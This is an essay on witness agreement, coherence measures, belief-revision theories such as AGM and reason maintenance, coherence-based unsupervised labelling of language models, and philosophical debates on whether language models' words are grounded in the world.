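Lewis's witnesses can be much less reliable than this because his example has many possible answers. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit only 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. One witness who names John raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 20%. Two who name him raise it to 36%, and ten raise it to 99.7%. But if each witness names the culprit only 10% of the time, which is no better than picking a suspect at random, the probability of his guilt stays at 10% even after ten reports.

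Lewis accepted this limit and held that reports need some initial credibility before their agreement can add to it. BonJour disagreed, and claimed that agreement among independent witnesses could establish their story even if no report had any credibility alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the proof against him, which Michael Huemer published in 1997 and Erik Olsson generalised in 2002. If a single report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness must be just as likely to make the report when the claim is false as when it is true. If two such reports are also independent given whether the claim is true, the probability of hearing both is the product of their separate probabilities. This product is the same whether the claim is true or false, so hearing both reports also leaves the claim's probability unchanged.

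The proof depends on that definition of independence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses are honest and saw the crime, and a 90% chance that both are lying to protect the culprit, each naming one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A single report that names John leaves the probability that he is guilty at 10%. The probability that the witnesses are honest and agree is 0.1, and the probability that they are lying and happen to agree is 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 0.1. So if both name John, the probability that he is guilty rises to 50%.

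This is close to what BonJour wanted, since reports that are worthless on their own become useful together. This works because the witnesses' honesty is linked, and their agreement is evidence that they are honest. But the calculation still needs a prior probability that they are honest, which we can't get from their stories.

### Whether a more coherent story is more likely to be true

Witnesses rarely say exactly the same thing, so philosophers have tried to measure how well different statements fit together. One measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's divides the probability that all are true by what it would be if the statements were independent. If two witnesses both say that John, one of ten equally likely suspects, is guilty, the first measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If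 both say only that the culprit is John, Paul or Mary, the first still gives 1, but Shogenji's falls to about 3.3 because agreement on a less specific claim is less striking.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (in 2003) and Olsson (in 2005) proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true. They assumed conditions that favour coherence: the sources are independent, each has some credibility, and the comparison holds their reliability fixed. They also assumed that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the sources say.

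A small example shows how Bovens and Hartmann's proof works. In each of two stories, three witnesses make one statement apiece, and the prior chance that all three statements are true is 10%. In story S there is also a 30% chance that exactly one is false and a 60% chance that all are false. In story T there is a 10% chance that exactly one is false and an 80% chance that exactly two are. Let *x* be the chance that a witness makes a statement when it is false, divided by the chance when it is true. Each false statement then multiplies the probability of hearing the reports by *x*, and Bayes's theorem gives the chance that the whole story is true:

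- Story S: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3*x* + 0.6*x*³)
- Story T: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1*x* + 0.8*x*²)

With good witnesses (*x* = 0.1), S has a 77% chance of being true and T has an 85% chance. With poor ones (*x* = 0.5), the chances are 31% for S and 29% for T. The order reverses even though the content of the stories stays the same. A measure that ranks S and T the same way in both cases, even as tied, is therefore wrong in at least one of them.

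Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. If their claim is surprising, their agreement is stronger evidence that they are reliable, but the claim is also less likely to begin with. Which effect is greater depends on how likely the witnesses were to be reliable before they agreed. So for any measure of coherence that varies with how surprising the claim is, one can choose that likelihood to produce a counterexample.

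These theorems rule out a guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, but coherence could still be a good rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the set that was more coherent by almost any established measure was also more probable in most cases. Huemer and others have questioned the theorems' conditions, including the definition of independence. Olsson points out that incoherence remains a useful warning that something needs revision.

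*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a theorem by Predd and colleagues that proves this last point for forecasts whose probabilities contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. The penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, and changing both probabilities to 50% would reduce it to 0.50. A similar correction exists for every incoherent forecast under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. But the theorem guarantees only an improvement on the original incoherent forecast. A forecaster who gives rain a 0% chance and no rain a 100% chance is coherent, but receives a penalty of 2 if it rains.

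### Training a model to label data coherently

Researchers have used coherence to get better answers from language models without telling them which answers are right. An early method by Burns and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity so that its probabilities for a statement and the statement's negation would add up to one. Many features of text besides truth can satisfy that rule. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

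ICM starts with a pretrained model, a set of claims and no labels. A claim might be that one solution to a maths problem is correct, and its label is "true" or "false". The method searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. For each claim, the software shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability the model gives to that claim's label. The mutual predictability score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. With 100 claims, the score is about −10.5 if the model gives every label a probability of 0.9, and about −51 if it gives each one 0.6.

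Giving every claim the same label would also score well, because a model that has seen 99 claims marked "true" will confidently predict "true" for the last. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for each logical inconsistency:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistencies)

Wen and colleagues usually set the weight α at 50. Under the consistency rules, two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. Without the second rule, the search almost always ended up giving every comparison of chatbot responses the same label.

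Consistency alone cannot distinguish a sensible set of labels from its reverse. In an example from the paper, one set labels honesty as more harmless than lying and correct code as more harmless than cheating on software tests. The reversed set also satisfies the consistency rules. ICM selects the first set because the pretrained model assigns those labels a higher probability, given its understanding of "harmless".

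Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. It repairs any inconsistency by trying the permitted combinations and keeping the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

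The last rule helps the search escape a poor early set of labels. With the paper's settings, ICM would keep a change that lowers the score by 2 about 82% of the time at the first step and about 21% at the thousandth. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels and tested them on new examples:

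| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with reference labels |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with reference labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% with crowd-workers' labels |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with reference labels |

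On the last task, people were right an estimated 60% of the time. The estimate is rough because it comes from five annotators and 100 pairs of posts, but the gap is large. ICM nearly matched training on the true answers on a task where human judgement would have been a poor source of training labels. The comparison was possible only because the bloggers had stated their gender, which gave the test a reference independent of both the model and the annotators.

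The results surprised the researchers, who deleted the labels from the data and had a co-author replicate the work with separate code to check that none had leaked into the procedure. They also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model trained with ICM. On average, the chatbot matched a version trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models assigned the scores, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with known answers.

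Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They asked the model which poem was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than chance. On this task the model is like a witness who is right half the time, because nothing in its concept of a good poem favours the sun. Its labels could fit together well without matching this person's taste.

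### Where the supervision comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability the model assigns to the whole set, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. ICM instead conditions each label on all the others, so the paper treats it as a closely related method.

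The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most likely answers. In one example, a model predicts which sauces a person puts on burgers and fries. There is a 30% chance that the person puts mayonnaise on both. Mustard is more likely on burgers and ketchup is more likely on fries, each at 35%, but the chance of that combination is only 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers.

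Qiu and colleagues locate the supervision in the model's prior, which already contains what the model learned from its training text. Their mathematics expresses this in bits, the length of the shortest message that could encode a set of answers under the prior. If the model finds the true answers predictable, the message is short. They prove a lower limit on accuracy when a method balances coherence against *N* correctly labelled examples:

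accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*]

*G* is twice the number of bits needed to encode the true answers, plus about 1.44, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 labelled examples and δ at 5%, the formula guarantees at least 54% accuracy if the true answers take 50 bits, but only 10% if they take 200. So the guarantee weakens as the true answers become less probable under the model.

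The theorem assumes some correct labels, but ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that coherence under a well-trained prior has much the same effect as fitting labelled examples. They also warn that their result concerns a worst-case limit and does not show that coherence beats other methods in practice.

The paper responds to the objection that the method might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory by arguing that the prior makes most such theories improbable, because they clash with the training data. This is a good reply for subjects that the training text covers well. It is much weaker where the text repeats a shared mistake, and the paper says that accuracy can become arbitrarily poor when the questions concern a niche barely covered in the model's training.

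Their own experiment shows that it is also difficult to know when to stop revising. A small Llama model answered 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly revised each answer in light of the others. Over 100 trials, average accuracy rose from about 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. But accuracy peaked at different times in different trials, and the peaks averaged 46%. Early versions sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers drew half of each new round from the model's original behaviour. They suggest stopping when accuracy starts to fall, which requires some way of measuring accuracy other than coherence.

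### Coherent explanations that name the wrong cause

People often judge a model by whether its explanation makes sense. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether sensible explanations identify the real cause of a result. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model read measurements, stated what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the outcome.

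One task was to make ten small programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translates them into machine instructions. The model had only indirect signs of the processor's activity, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory, the cache. The changes improved performance 72% of the time, but the model's stated mechanism matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%.

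In the other task, the model tuned the training of a small image classifier and could see the errors and other training statistics directly. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but only 60% of its changes helped. Once, it correctly diagnosed unstable training, but after its attempted fix the error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

The gap between success and correct explanation was therefore +31 points in the first task and −30 in the second. Chacón Sartori puts the difference at 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3. That interval is wide, and the study has one author and two tasks. Besides what the model could observe, the tasks differed in the number of possible changes, with 12 in one and 24 in the other. In a side experiment on the compiler task, average success rates were only 20% to 33%, and Chacón Sartori does not explain how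 these fit with the 72%.

An explanation counted as correct if the predicted quantity changed as the model had said it would. Crude processor measurements make a true explanation harder both to find and to confirm, so some of the 59% that failed may have been right. Chacón Sartori also assumed coherence rather than measuring it, because the required output format made the model link each observation to a hypothesis and an action. The cache example is still a clear case of the problem, because the explanation was plausible and the program ran faster, but the miss rate did not fall.

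## The view that everything can be revised, but not equally easily

In Chacón Sartori's experiment, the cache-miss count contradicted the model's explanation. The obvious conclusion was that the explanation was wrong, but the counter could have been faulty. Several philosophers hold that people facing such a conflict may give up any of the beliefs involved, including their trust in the measurement, but should be much slower to give up some than others. They disagree about which beliefs to give up last.

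### Planks, webs, hinges and crosswords

Neurath compared scientists to sailors who can replace any plank of their ship but, having no dry dock, must stand on some planks while they change others. He gave no statement permanent protection. Scientists have to keep most of what they accept at any one time because they need it to judge the rest, but they can replace those statements later. The image does not settle which plank to change first, though it leaves room for contact with the world, since a rotten plank leaks even if the crew have agreed that it is sound.

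In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges, an image he later changed to a web. Statements such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street" are near the edge. Someone who sees only wooden houses there will usually drop that statement and little else. Logic and mathematics are near the middle, where a change would force changes almost everywhere.

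Quine thought people could revise even these, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law that either a statement or its negation is true. People could also keep the statement about Elm Street, for instance by deciding they had hallucinated the wooden houses. He would protect the middle of the web because he preferred a small change to a large one that dealt with the same experience. But the number of beliefs that depend on a statement does not measure how well anyone has tested it. If engineers had used a wrong figure for the strength of steel in a thousand designs, the figure would still be wrong, even though correcting it would disturb a thousand calculations.

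Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a different reason for protecting some beliefs in *On Certainty* (1969), a set of notes published after his death. People hold these beliefs fixed because their tests depend on them. Someone who runs an experiment may doubt many things, but not the existence of the apparatus. Wittgenstein compared such beliefs to hinges, which must stay put if the door is to turn. They have no special evidence behind them. He thought his having two hands was, in normal circumstances, as certain as anything he could offer as evidence for it.

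A hinge in one inquiry can be the subject of another. Wittgenstein also wrote of a riverbed that slowly shifts under the water, and observed that the same sentence can be a rule for testing at one time and something to test at another. For example, he treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, but his notes came out in the year of the first landing.

Susan Haack, who had criticised BonJour's coherence theory, proposed in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) that evidence works like a crossword. The clues stand for experience, and the crossing entries stand for beliefs that support one another. Suppose the clue for a five-letter word is "large African animal". HIPPO and RHINO both fit. If the clue for a crossing word is "frozen water" and ICE puts an I in the third square, RHINO is the better answer.

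ICE supports RHINO because it has its own clue. If the solver had written ICE only because it fitted RHINO, it would give RHINO no extra support. On Haack's account, the strength of an entry depends on how well its clue and the crossing entries support it, how secure the crossing entries are independently of it, and how much of the grid is complete. This lets entries support each other without the circular reasoning that worried foundationalists.

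In Haack's crossword analogy, a solver can erase any entry, but changing the clues to fit the entries is no longer solving the same puzzle. This suggests protecting the evidence, whereas Quine's picture protects the theories that many other beliefs depend on. Quine's advice is sensible when a single odd observation conflicts with arithmetic, but it can also protect a popular mistake.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

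In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a mathematical theory of how to change a set of beliefs, called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of work on changes to legal codes, while programmers were developing similar methods for updating databases. AGM represents a person's or a program's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. No real reasoner could list all of that, but the assumption simplifies the mathematics.

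The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing, even if the result contradicts itself.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences to ensure that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough of the old sentences to keep the set consistent.

Revision combines the other two operations. The usual definition is K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". For example, a chemical plant's computer might store the belief that the pressure in a tank is below 5 bar. To accept a report that the pressure is 7 bar, it first removes the old belief, which contradicts the report, and then adds the new one.

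There are usually several ways to carry out a contraction, just as there were several ways to make the file about the bridge and the lorries consistent. As Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), a demand for coherence may require a change without specifying how to make it.

Gärdenfors's solution was to rank sentences by entrenchment, which is how strongly we resist giving each one up. When something must go, the least entrenched sentences go first. If one sentence implies another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because nobody can give up the second and keep the first. A statement of the form "A and B" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts. Only logical truths can have the highest rank, so every belief about the world is open to revision. This is close to Quine's view, except that Quine would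 also allow changes to logic.

These rules do not determine how most beliefs rank. Gärdenfors suggested keeping the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so a law of nature would normally outrank a single factual statement. This has the same weakness as Quine's economy, because the single statement may be the observation that refutes the law.

### When the input is only an assertion

Entrenchment gives less protection than the name suggests. AGM's success postulate requires that p is always in K * p, so the system accepts every new sentence it receives for revision. The ranking affects only which old sentences it removes.

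Suppose the plant computer's best-tested belief is that the tank bursts at 10 bar, and a visitor types in that it does not. Under the success postulate, the computer must accept the visitor's sentence and drop its own belief, however entrenched. If an engineer then types the opposite, the engineer's sentence replaces the visitor's. Anyone who can type into the computer can therefore overturn any of its beliefs about the world, so none of those beliefs can serve as an anchor.

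The postulate makes sense if someone has already established that the input is true, and AGM began by assuming that new evidence is more reliable than old beliefs. But a person's statement is not reliable just because it is new. One remedy is for the computer to accept only that the statement was made. It can safely accept "a visitor said at 15:10 that the tank does not burst at 10 bar", because that is true even if the visitor was wrong. It then needs further rules for deciding whether to believe the visitor.

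Other remedies change the postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes methods of non-prioritised revision, which do not automatically accept new information. In semi-revision, the system adds the new sentence and then removes any contradiction by giving up either that sentence or some of the old ones. Selective revision accepts only part of the input. For example, if a report says that a valve is leaking and that somebody sabotaged it, a computer might accept only that the valve is leaking.

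Makinson's screened revision, published in 1997, gives the system a set of core beliefs. If the input contradicts the core, the system rejects it. Otherwise the system accepts the input and revises its other beliefs without removing any core belief. If "the tank bursts at 10 bar" is in the core, the visitor's sentence has no effect.

The choice of core matters a great deal. If it contains "sensor 7 is reliable", the computer will reject an inspector's true report that sensor 7 is faulty. A core also screens out only what contradicts it, so the visitor could still get the computer to accept that an open valve is shut. Credibility-limited revision avoids the second problem by accepting only inputs from a list of credible sentences. But the basic version doesn't take the speaker into account, so it treats "the valve is shut" the same from a visitor as from an inspector unless the sentence includes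 its source.

Database engineers use a strict form of protected core, which they call integrity constraints. These are rules that every stored record must satisfy, for example that a pressure can't be negative or that every reading must name a sensor on the plant's list. The software cancels any change that would break a rule, whether the director or a trainee requests it. The constraints are an anchor for ordinary users, but an administrator with the right permissions can usually remove them.

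A constraint can keep out a reading with no source, but not a false reading from a listed sensor. It can even obstruct a correction. Suppose a rule allows the status "safe" only for tanks with a working sensor. If an inspector tried to mark a safe tank's only sensor as faulty, the database would refuse the entry until the inspector also changed the tank's status. A careful designer would let the inspector make both changes in one step. Otherwise, the recorded belief that the tank is safe would prevent anyone from recording the evidence against it.

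### Truth maintenance and a faulty sensor

In 1979 Jon Doyle, an American computer scientist, designed a program that keeps a reason for each belief. He first called it a truth maintenance system but later preferred "reason maintenance", which is more accurate because the program never checks whether anything is true. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes a system in which each statement is either "in", meaning currently held, or "out". A reason lists the statements that must be in, the statements that must be out, and the conclusion that follows if both conditions are met. A statement with an unconditional reason is a premise.

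Sensor 7 on the tank shows 3 bar at 14:00, and the computer concludes that the tank is safe. An hour later an inspector reports that the sensor is faulty. The records might look like this:

| Statement | Reason on file | Before the inspection | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 7 showed 3 bar at 14:00 | Premise | In | In |
| Sensor 7 is faulty | None, then the inspector's report | Out | In |
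| The pressure is below 5 bar | Sensor 7 showed 3 bar, unless sensor 7 is faulty | In | Out |
| The tank is safe | The pressure is below 5 bar | In | Out |

The inspector said nothing about the tank's safety, but the system drops its belief that the tank is safe because the only reason for that belief is gone. If a second gauge had also shown 3 bar, the system would still have had a good reason for its belief about the pressure, and it would still count the tank as safe.

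Doyle's system also requires that the chain of reasons behind each belief not be circular. For example, a control-room screen might list a tank as safe because the shift report does, while the shift report lists it as safe because the screen does. Once the sensor no longer supports them, the system drops both statements. Doyle calls a belief "grounded" if a noncircular chain leads from it back to the reasons on file. This sense is narrower than dependence on the world, because a premise may be false.

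A separate part of the program deals with contradictions, though the user must specify which statements conflict. Suppose nobody has inspected sensor 7, but the program receives a report that the relief valve has opened, which happens only above 6 bar. The program traces the contradiction back to an assumption, here that the sensor's reading gives the true pressure, and defeats it by adding a reason to believe that the sensor is faulty. It never deletes a premise, and it leaves in place any contradiction that rests entirely on premises and strict inferences.

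A system that stores no reasons, by contrast, can keep the belief that the tank is safe. After the inspection, it removes "the pressure is below 5 bar" and keeps "if the pressure is below 5 bar, the tank is safe" and "the tank is safe". These two sentences do not contradict each other, so a system that only restores consistency does not need to change anything else. A rule to keep as many beliefs as possible favours keeping the belief that the tank is safe.

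The result depends on what the computer stores. Some versions of belief revision work on a belief base, a list of basic sentences from which the others follow. If the base contains only the claim about the pressure and the conditional, removing the claim about the pressure also removes the conclusion that the tank is safe. If somebody has copied "the tank is safe" into the base as a separate entry, it stays. Before the inspection, the two bases imply the same things, so nobody could tell them apart by querying the computer's beliefs.

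An inspector can stop believing that the tank is safe without believing that it is dangerous. Suppose that the pressure is below 5 bar 90% of the time, and that the sensor has a 2% chance of being stuck at 3 bar regardless of the pressure. For simplicity, assume that a working sensor shows 3 bar if and only if the pressure is below 5 bar. A reading of 3 bar then raises the probability of low pressure to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02), or 99.8%. When the inspector finds that the sensor is stuck, the probability falls back to 90%.

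The calculation works because its input is what the sensor displayed. If the input had instead been the statement "the pressure is below 5 bar", the software would have given that statement a probability of 1. The standard rule for updating probabilities could then never lower it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This differs from the problem with an ordinary AGM system, which gives up its old beliefs too readily when it receives an assertion.

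### Gärdenfors against Doyle

In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992, first published in 1990), Gärdenfors used a malfunctioning measuring instrument as an example of when people must give up beliefs. So he and Doyle agreed about the tank, but disagreed about whether a system needs a record of reasons to handle such cases correctly.

Gärdenfors thought that entrenchment could do the same job. His example was a man named Oscar who wears a hat, perhaps only because it is raining. For the tank, the outcome depends on two sentences that both follow from the belief that the pressure is below 5 bar:

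- A: the pressure is below 5 bar or the tank is safe.
- B: the pressure is below 5 bar or the tank is not safe.

Together, A and B imply that the pressure is below 5 bar, so a system that removes this belief must give up at least one of them. If A is less entrenched, the system gives up A and also the belief that the tank is safe, because that belief implies A. If B is less entrenched, the system gives up B and keeps the belief that the tank is safe. B means that the tank is not safe unless the pressure is low, so a designer who knows that safety depends on the pressure will rank B above A, and the system will correctly drop the belief that the tank is safe.

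Doyle answered that nobody had shown how to recover reasons from such a ranking in general. Under one proposed definition, a belief is a reason for another if removing the first also removes the second. With two working gauges, neither reading would count as a reason to think the tank is safe, because that belief would survive the loss of either reading. The definition also allows three beliefs to be reasons for one another in a circle.

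Gärdenfors also argued that keeping track of where beliefs came from is "intellectually extremely costly" and rarely worthwhile, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared how much work the two methods take. When no reason contains an "unless", the time to update a reason maintenance system grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. Reasons with exceptions, like the one for sensor 7, can take exponentially longer in the worst case, but so can revision with a fixed entrenchment ranking. A ranking that contained all the information in the reasons would also need updating whenever the reasons changed.

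Gärdenfors's point about the effort of recording reasons for beliefs is convincing for most of what an adult knows. Few people remember who told them that Paris is the capital of France, and they lose nothing by forgetting. But sensors fail regularly, and a false belief that a tank is safe can kill people, so the plant has good reason to keep the records despite the effort.

Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman cited experiments in which people forgot their reasons for a belief and often kept it after the original evidence was discredited. Doyle accepted that people behave this way but denied that computers should. Harman also thought it rational to keep a belief until there is a special reason to doubt it. Doyle showed that his system could follow that policy too, by giving each belief the reason "hold this unless someone has directly challenged it". That policy would be bad for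 the tank, because the inspector challenged the sensor and not the conclusion.

Doyle's proposal leaves the hardest choice open. When two instruments disagree, a system might keep the newer reading, the more specific one or the one with more authority, and these criteria can conflict. He argued that combining them into a single ranking is like combining voters' preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting method can do this while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions.

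Two years later, *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (del Val, 1994) proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them is mainly about convenience and efficiency. But the equivalence does not help a computer that stores neither the reasons for its beliefs nor a ranking that reflects those reasons. When its sensor fails, nothing it has stored connects the fault with the belief that the tank is safe.

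### What to protect

Protecting the belief that the tank is safe would have blocked the inspector's discovery. These theories suggest four better candidates for protection, none of which determines in advance whether the tank is safe.

A record of what somebody or something observed can be kept even when the conclusion drawn from it is dropped. After the inspection, it was still true that sensor 7 had shown 3 bar at 14:00, so the plant could keep that entry without keeping the conclusion. Such records have the same role as Haack's clues and Doyle's premises. They can still contain errors, as Neurath and Schlick both recognised, but staff can add a correction and leave the original entry visible. If staff could replace the entry with whatever the current theory predicts, nobody could later use it to test that theory.

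The record also has to include the source of each observation. The inspector's report would be useless if the computer had stored "3 bar" without the sensor's number. Sources also show whether two reports of low pressure are independent or both come from sensor 7.

The checking procedure is closest to Wittgenstein's hinges. An inspector might compare sensor 7 with a reference gauge and fail the sensor if their readings differ by more than 0.2 bar. If the plant's managers could raise the limit to 5 bar after seeing the result, almost any sensor would pass. Engineers may have good reasons to improve the procedure, but they should do that between inspections, when no particular result depends on it.

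Finally, the question needs a stable definition. In learning theory, which studies how inquiry can reach true beliefs, a question divides all the ways the world could be into groups, and an answer picks out one group. The plant's question divides them by whether the pressure is below 5 bar. If the pressure rises to 7 bar and the operators agree that "safe" will now mean below 8, their records will be consistent and nobody will have lied, but the new definition will not make the tank less likely to burst.

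Any of these can be wrong. A clock may be slow, a label may be on the wrong sensor, the reference gauge may have drifted, and 5 bar may be too high a limit for an old tank. So somebody has to be able to correct them, but the operators should not be able to do so just by agreeing among themselves, because the records and tests are there to check the operators' claims.

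## The view that human text already ties language models to the world

A plant's log gives a pressure of 3 bar at 14:00 because a sensor was attached to a tank. Much of what people write has a similar history, in which somebody looked, measured or asked and then wrote down the result. Language models learn from such text, and several philosophers think that its history connects a model's words to the world even if the model has no sensor of its own. If they are right, the model may already have inherited an anchor from the people who wrote its training text. Their opponents think that only those people have this connection.

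### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued against the connection with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it starts answering one of the castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has encountered the word "coconut" only as a signal that occurs near certain other signals.

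Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked a question such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the thought experiment the castaways might never notice the switch. Bender and Koller can still say that the messages mean nothing, because they define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. But since the octopus no longer gets anything wrong, the argument then depends on the reader's intuition about it.

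The octopus still could not answer some questions. If a castaway asks whether the spring on the other island has dried up since this morning, the earlier messages do not contain the answer. But someone on the mainland who understands English and had read the whole correspondence could not answer either. Not knowing a new fact is therefore a different failing from not meaning anything, although the octopus has both failings.

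### Borrowed grounding

One suggestion is that models are grounded indirectly, through other people's experience. The usual comparison is with blind people, who know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad, who posed the original symbol grounding problem, replies that blind people understand these descriptions because many of the words already connect to things they can touch and hear. A model that only processes text has no such words to build on.

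In his later reply to Floridi and two co-authors, Harnad calls what language models do "cheating", because they draw on a vast record left by people who did the grounding themselves. But he accepts that an ungrounded model can teach a grounded person. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn from a chatbot what a zebra is, as they could from a printed dictionary, because only the learner has to understand the words in the definition.

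The paper Harnad was discussing reaches a similar verdict with more mathematics. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two ways of getting from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult reliable writings and interpret them. Or the person can type a prompt and interpret the model's output. For a person in situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the claims that an ideally informed reader could draw from the writings, and let P_AI(*h*) be the claims that people read in the model's output. The model succeeds if

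P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that the reader could have drawn every claim in the output from the writings. Any other claim is a hallucination. If the writings support only the claims that Paris is the capital of France and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, an output that gives just the first claim succeeds. One that adds that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin fails.

This test compares the model with human writing, so a falsehood that reliable writers share would pass, as Floridi and colleagues acknowledge. People also have direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded, which they sum up as "inheritance is not possession". They do not think a camera would solve the problem, because a digital image is another representation. They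 have the same doubt about present-day robots, which process sensor data but lack the kind of experience people have.

That is a very demanding condition. A weather station has no experience either, but its display changes when the air warms. If a robot drops a cup, registers the fall and tightens its grip next time, it has a channel to the facts, whatever else it lacks. Harnad instead thinks that grounding takes the ability to act on things in the world, and that a robot with the full range of human abilities would be grounded.

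### Words that refer because of their history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend the connection with an example about a logic student named Luke. The only sentence Luke has read about the mathematician Peano wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anybody.

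Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference between Luke and the ants by the history of the name. Luke picked it up from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because of the word's history and partly because they defer to experts. A model trained on Luke's sentence might acquire the name as he did. People who object that models receive only strings of symbols overlook the histories of those strings.

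Whether a model belongs to the community of speakers is harder to settle, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim a decisive argument. One objection is that a speaker must intend to refer to something. They reply that Luke intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem but still refers to Peano, so that kind of intention does not determine what a name refers to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that speakers may still need a simpler intention, just to refer to a thing, which someone can have while knowing nothing about its nature or how the word came to refer to it. Luke can have that intention, but it is doubtful that a model has any intentions.

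Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that language models have a grounding problem. He traces the problem to the theory that the mind is a computer that manipulates inner symbols. Those symbols would need something to give them meaning, but he thinks words in a natural language need this only on questionable theories of meaning. According to Floridi and colleagues, he holds that the meaning of words lies in their use, and that training on people's judgements brings models into some of the rule-governed practices of language. They reply that a thing can be used in a practice without taking part in it, as a chess clock is used in a tournament but is not a player. In their view, a speaker takes part only if it can give reasons and answer for what it asserts.

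Rhee (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, suggesting that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which training builds from the traces that human practice leaves in language. A model can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas because people write about the two cities differently. Rhee does not think this amounts to human reference or understanding.

### Internal states with a job to do

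Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most detailed case that text-trained models can have referential grounding, the link that makes a representation be about a particular thing. They set two conditions for this grounding. Brain cells that respond to edges in what an animal sees illustrate both.

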